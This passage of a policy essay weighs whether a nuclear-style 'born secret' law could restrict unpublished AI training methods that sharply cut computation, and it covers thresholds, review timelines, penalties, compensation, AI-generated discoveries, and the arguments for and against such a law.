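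Critics have mostly attacked the general approach. Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. After the June order, Sherman (2026) pointed out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data had fared far worse than controls on physical goods. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that nobody could "maintain a monopoly over math", because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

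### A sample definition

A law that covered "all data" on training AI, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons, would make millions of students and programmers into holders of secrets. It would therefore need a threshold. It might read:

> "Restricted algorithm data" means any unpublished method of training general-purpose AI models that reaches a given level of ability with at most a fifth of the computation the best published method needs, together with the details needed to carry it out. It does not include a method that works for only one application, or a mathematical result that does not describe how to train a model.

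The fivefold threshold is a judgement about what counts as unusual. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a fivefold saving equals about 18 months of ordinary progress.

Three papers show how the definition would work:

- **A hundredfold saving.** The researcher in the previous section writes up her general training method. The definition clearly covers this paper.
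- **A model that finds tumours in X-rays.** A hospital team trains it with published methods. The definition clearly excludes the paper, which has a single application and no new training method.
- **The transformer.** In 2017 Google researchers published this design, which most leading language models now use. Suppose they had submitted the paper under this law.

The transformer is a hard case because its authors tested it mainly on translation, so they could have argued that it had only one application. A 2024 study estimated that it cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That is above the fivefold threshold, but nobody had the estimate when the paper came out. If the method had been secret from birth, the authors would have broken the law without any way of knowing. A tenfold threshold would have spared them, but it would also have left one of the most important advances in the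 history of AI uncovered by the law.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how governments could enforce limits on AI research, notes that the field has no strong basis for predicting how a change in development will affect a model's abilities. A method that saves a lot of computation on a small model may save little on a large one. Researchers could also avoid the law by not running the comparison that would show how much their method saves.

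A company could split a discovery, too. If four papers each reduce computation by a factor of 1.5 and the savings multiply, together they reduce it by a factor of just over five. Each paper is legal, but anyone who reads all four has the restricted method. Officials who classify nuclear information can restrict a combination of individually harmless facts, but in AI almost every new system combines many small published improvements. The Atomic Energy Commission faced a similar choice in the 1960s between a vague definition and one full of loopholes.

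The treaty restricts research that would "dramatically reduce" the necessary computation, instead of setting a numerical threshold. An international body would interpret the phrase and change the categories as AI develops. Officials could then respond to surprises, but researchers would have less warning about what was forbidden.

### When secrecy would begin

Secrecy from birth is easier to justify for bomb designs than for AI algorithms, because the people who draw bomb designs generally know what they are for. An AI researcher often can't tell whether a method is important until she has tried it on several models. By then she may have discussed it with colleagues, put the code on a company server and asked an AI system to check it.

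It would be fairer for secrecy to begin when an official sends the researcher a written order, though the law would then be closer to a patent secrecy order than to a born-secret law. Without a patent application to read, officials might not learn of the method before its author published it, so the law would also need a duty to report.

A compromise would make a method secret temporarily once its developers have measured a fivefold saving. They would report it, and the secrecy would end automatically unless officials issued an order within, say, 30 days. Executive Order 13526 also gives agencies 30 days to decide whether contractors' work needs classifying. The nuclear rule on private information has no deadline, but that matters less in nuclear research, where few private researchers make relevant discoveries.

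### Who would decide

The Secretary of Energy can classify private nuclear work. An official that senior could decide on a few AI methods a year, but would depend on advisers who understood them. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most capable models for weaknesses. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes and might want to use a discovery itself, which would give it a reason to favour secrecy. The law could let the NSA advise but leave the decision to someone else.

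Changing the definition could take longer than individual decisions. Mark and Scher calculate that White House reviewers can spend up to 90 days on a proposed rule and another 90 on the final version, with 30 to 60 days in between for public comment. That adds up to as much as eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. If computation needs keep falling threefold a year, they would halve in that time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from some of these steps. That would make the law faster to update, but public comments also let researchers point out when a definition covers harmless work. In the 1960s, such comments helped stop the Atomic Energy Commission's plan to control private nuclear research.

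### Published work and notice to researchers

Officials can keep a bomb design classified after it is published and refuse to confirm that it is right, which leaves readers unsure. The same approach would work poorly for a training method, because anyone with enough chips can run the code and see whether it works.

An AI law should therefore exempt whatever is already public, including work published abroad. If a laboratory in Paris or Beijing publishes a method, keeping Americans silent about it would only put them at a disadvantage. But the exemption would give an unhappy researcher a reason to leak a secret method anonymously. Congress could keep the penalty for the leaker while letting everyone else discuss the method.

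Researchers would also need to know what the law covered. The detailed guides to nuclear secrets are largely secret, because a list of sensitive facts would help a weapon designer. An AI list would have the same drawback if it named promising techniques. The sample definition avoids this by describing how much computation a method saves, not how it works, so the government could publish it in full. But a researcher would then have to run expensive tests to find out whether the law covered her method.

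The treaty would have officials answer researchers' questions about the boundary and keep in touch with people working near it. That might work with a few dozen laboratories. A student working alone would be much less likely to know whom to ask.

### Release and compensation

Restricted Data has no expiry date. Much of it stays useful to a would-be bomb maker for decades, but an AI method's advantage shrinks as others catch up. If methods improve threefold each year, ordinary progress would match even a hundredfold saving in a little over four years. This estimate is rough because a secret method might also combine with later ones, and progress might slow if researchers published less. A two-year limit with one renewal would still cover most of the period in which secrecy could help. The NSA's draft law on codes in the 1970s set a five-year limit.

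If an AI law required compensation, which the nuclear law generally does not, the cost to the government would depend on whether the law banned only disclosure or also use. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a training run and finds a method that cuts the cost to $10 million. If the company could still use the method in secret, it might lose little, since it would probably have kept the method from competitors anyway. If the law also banned use, the company could claim to have lost $990 million on its next model alone.

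University researchers, by contrast, might lack the chips to use the method, and publication may be the main reward for their work, so a payment based on lost sales would give them almost nothing. Congress could offer them a fixed award, or a research post to continue the work in secret. Scher and colleagues point to a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful research, so that they had less reason to sell their knowledge.

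### Penalties

The "reason to believe" test in section 224(b) of the Atomic Energy Act would be too broad for AI, because it covers disclosures that someone has reason to believe will give any foreign nation an advantage. Few people need a bomb design, but a cheaper way to train AI could help a French hospital or a Japanese bank. Almost anyone who published a useful method would have reason to expect it to benefit another country.

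A narrower crime would apply only to someone who had received a written order and knowingly disobeyed it. That would protect people who made an honest mistake, but some methods would spread before officials acted. The treaty calls for penalties in proportion to the offence. Its drafters suggest in a footnote that countries might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

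### Discoveries made by AI systems

Restricted Data can include a design that no person has conceived, and an AI law would need to cover such ideas too. If AI agents ran experiments over a weekend and found a method that gave a fivefold saving, the method could be secret before any employee had read about it. The company would have to protect the experiment records. It might also have to keep them out of the training data for its next model, which could otherwise reveal the method to customers.

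A customer might also ask a chatbot for a cheaper training method and get one that met the definition. It would be unfair to punish the customer, so the duty would have to fall on the company that ran the chatbot. That company could filter the answers, but only if it knew what to look for. If the customer downloaded the model and ran it at home, no company would be in a position to filter them.

The NSA case shows how quickly this problem could arise. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in widely used codes while testing unreleased models. Both are strengthening safeguards so that their models, including those their staff use, will not help develop new attacks. They have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. But if two laboratories made such discoveries within months of each other, others may follow,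 and an order to the first two would not stop them.

### 1946 and today

The table compares nuclear research in 1946 with AI research now. The AI researcher counts are 2025 estimates from Scher and colleagues, and Geo News reports the estimate of China's position.

| | Nuclear research in 1946 | AI research today |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | The government controlled the laboratories that had built the bomb | Private companies do much of the leading research |
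| Essential material | The new law banned private ownership of anything that could fuel a bomb | Private companies own the chips and rent them out |
| People | Most of the experts had worked on a secret project | About 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies; about 70,000 people at the top conferences |
| Earlier secrecy | Wartime rules already covered the whole field | Companies keep some methods secret and publish others |
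| Foreign rivals | No other country had a bomb | By some estimates, China's models are only 90 days behind |

Buchanan called AI the first revolutionary technology in a long time that the Defense Department had not funded. Because of that, he said, the government had less understanding of AI and less power to shape it than it had with nuclear weapons or space. He also worried that people at San Francisco house parties were discussing the techniques their companies used. A born-secret law would make some of those conversations crimes, but the police would rarely learn of them.

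Many AI researchers are also foreign nationals. One of Reuters' sources said some cryptographers could lose access to their own discoveries if the government classified the work. American companies would have to seek exemptions or limit important research to American staff. The people they excluded could take their skills to a rival abroad.

The main similarity with 1946 is that governments can track chips somewhat as they track uranium, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. A training method that needs less computing power matters so much because it lets people do more with chips that nobody is tracking.

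### The case for a narrow law

The best argument for a law is that nobody could take back a published shortcut to dangerous AI. Someone who learns how to build a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, so nuclear secrecy is only one of two barriers. Mark and Scher note that the physical barriers to building AI are much lower, which makes restricting information more important.

Discovering how to train models with a hundredth of the computation could also immediately undo other safeguards. The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations on the assumption that smaller runs are less dangerous. After the discovery, a run just under that limit could produce a model that used to need almost 10²⁶ operations. A run just under 10²², which nobody would monitor, could match one that used to need almost 10²⁴. Governments would need time to lower the limits and find the smaller groups of chips that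 could now train dangerous models.

Supporters can add that a narrow law would affect very few papers. Leading companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so the law would mainly stop a company or a departing employee from disclosing an exceptional method. It would also alert rivals less than the sudden silence of nuclear physicists did in the 1940s, because one more unpublished method would hardly stand out among those that companies already withhold.

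This argument is convincing only if the delay is long enough to use. In the NSA case, secrecy has a clear purpose because it gives people time to replace the codes. The government warned the public on 2 December without revealing how the attacks worked, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer codes by the middle of 2027. A cheaper training method has no such fix, so officials would have to say what they would do with the extra time, such as negotiating limits or securing chips, and show that they were doing it.

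### The case against

The strongest objection is that the delay might be very short, because American law would not bind Chinese or European laboratories. Scher and colleagues themselves estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped AI development, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Keeping one method secret while development continued might gain more or less time, depending on how hard the method was to find.

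A born-secret law would do harm immediately. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months of cryptography research to the pause, at a time when people urgently needed to know which codes were safe. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who warned that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A law covering AI training methods would likewise prevent outsiders who could find dangerous flaws in those methods from reading about them.

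Secrecy would also favour companies that already had the chips and the method. A start-up could not copy an advance it was not allowed to read about, so the law might produce the concentration that Andreessen complained of. EFF also worries that official secrecy would make it even harder for people to understand or appeal decisions about jobs, housing and insurance that private AI systems already influence.

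Finally, a court might strike the law down. Mark and Scher expect judges to demand hard evidence of direct and immediate harm, which is difficult to provide for a general method whose dangers depend on what people later build with it. They argue that the law should therefore include provisions that justify restraining publication. A finding by Congress that certain methods are dangerous would help the government, but a judge would still want evidence about the particular paper.

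These objections are strongest against automatic secrecy for a whole subject, and weaker against a temporary order on one exceptional method if officials can explain what the delay is for.

### Weaker options

The government could instead ask researchers to cooperate voluntarily, as it did with cryptographers in the 1980s. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes requiring high-risk organisations to submit their results for review before publication, possibly with automated classifiers to speed up the process. A voluntary system could use the same tools. It would need to be fast, because researchers who expected to wait months would be tempted to skip it. Human reviewers would also have to clear any harmless papers that a classifier flagged, which would be 1,000 papers if it wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000.

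The autumn pause on cryptography research shows how much officials can achieve just by asking. The companies reported their own discoveries, and the secret held for months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research. VandeHei approved of the cooperation but compared the NSA's wider role in reviewing unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime. A company that agrees to an informal request has no deadline to cite and no obvious way to appeal. A university or foreign laboratory that receives no request can continue its research.

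The government could contract with a company to keep a method secret for two years, or buy the method outright. The company's consent would avoid much of the constitutional problem. But the price could be very high for a method that saved hundreds of millions of dollars, and the contract would not bind a competitor that found the same method.

Congress could also let the government ask a judge to stop the publication of a particular method. The government would have to prove the danger, and everyone else could keep publishing. But officials would need to find out about the paper in time, and the lawsuit might convince foreign rivals that the method worked, just as the case against *The Progressive* made Morland's article more credible. The judge could hear the case in secret and limit the order to a few months, but the researcher's colleagues would still notice that she had stopped talking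 about her work.
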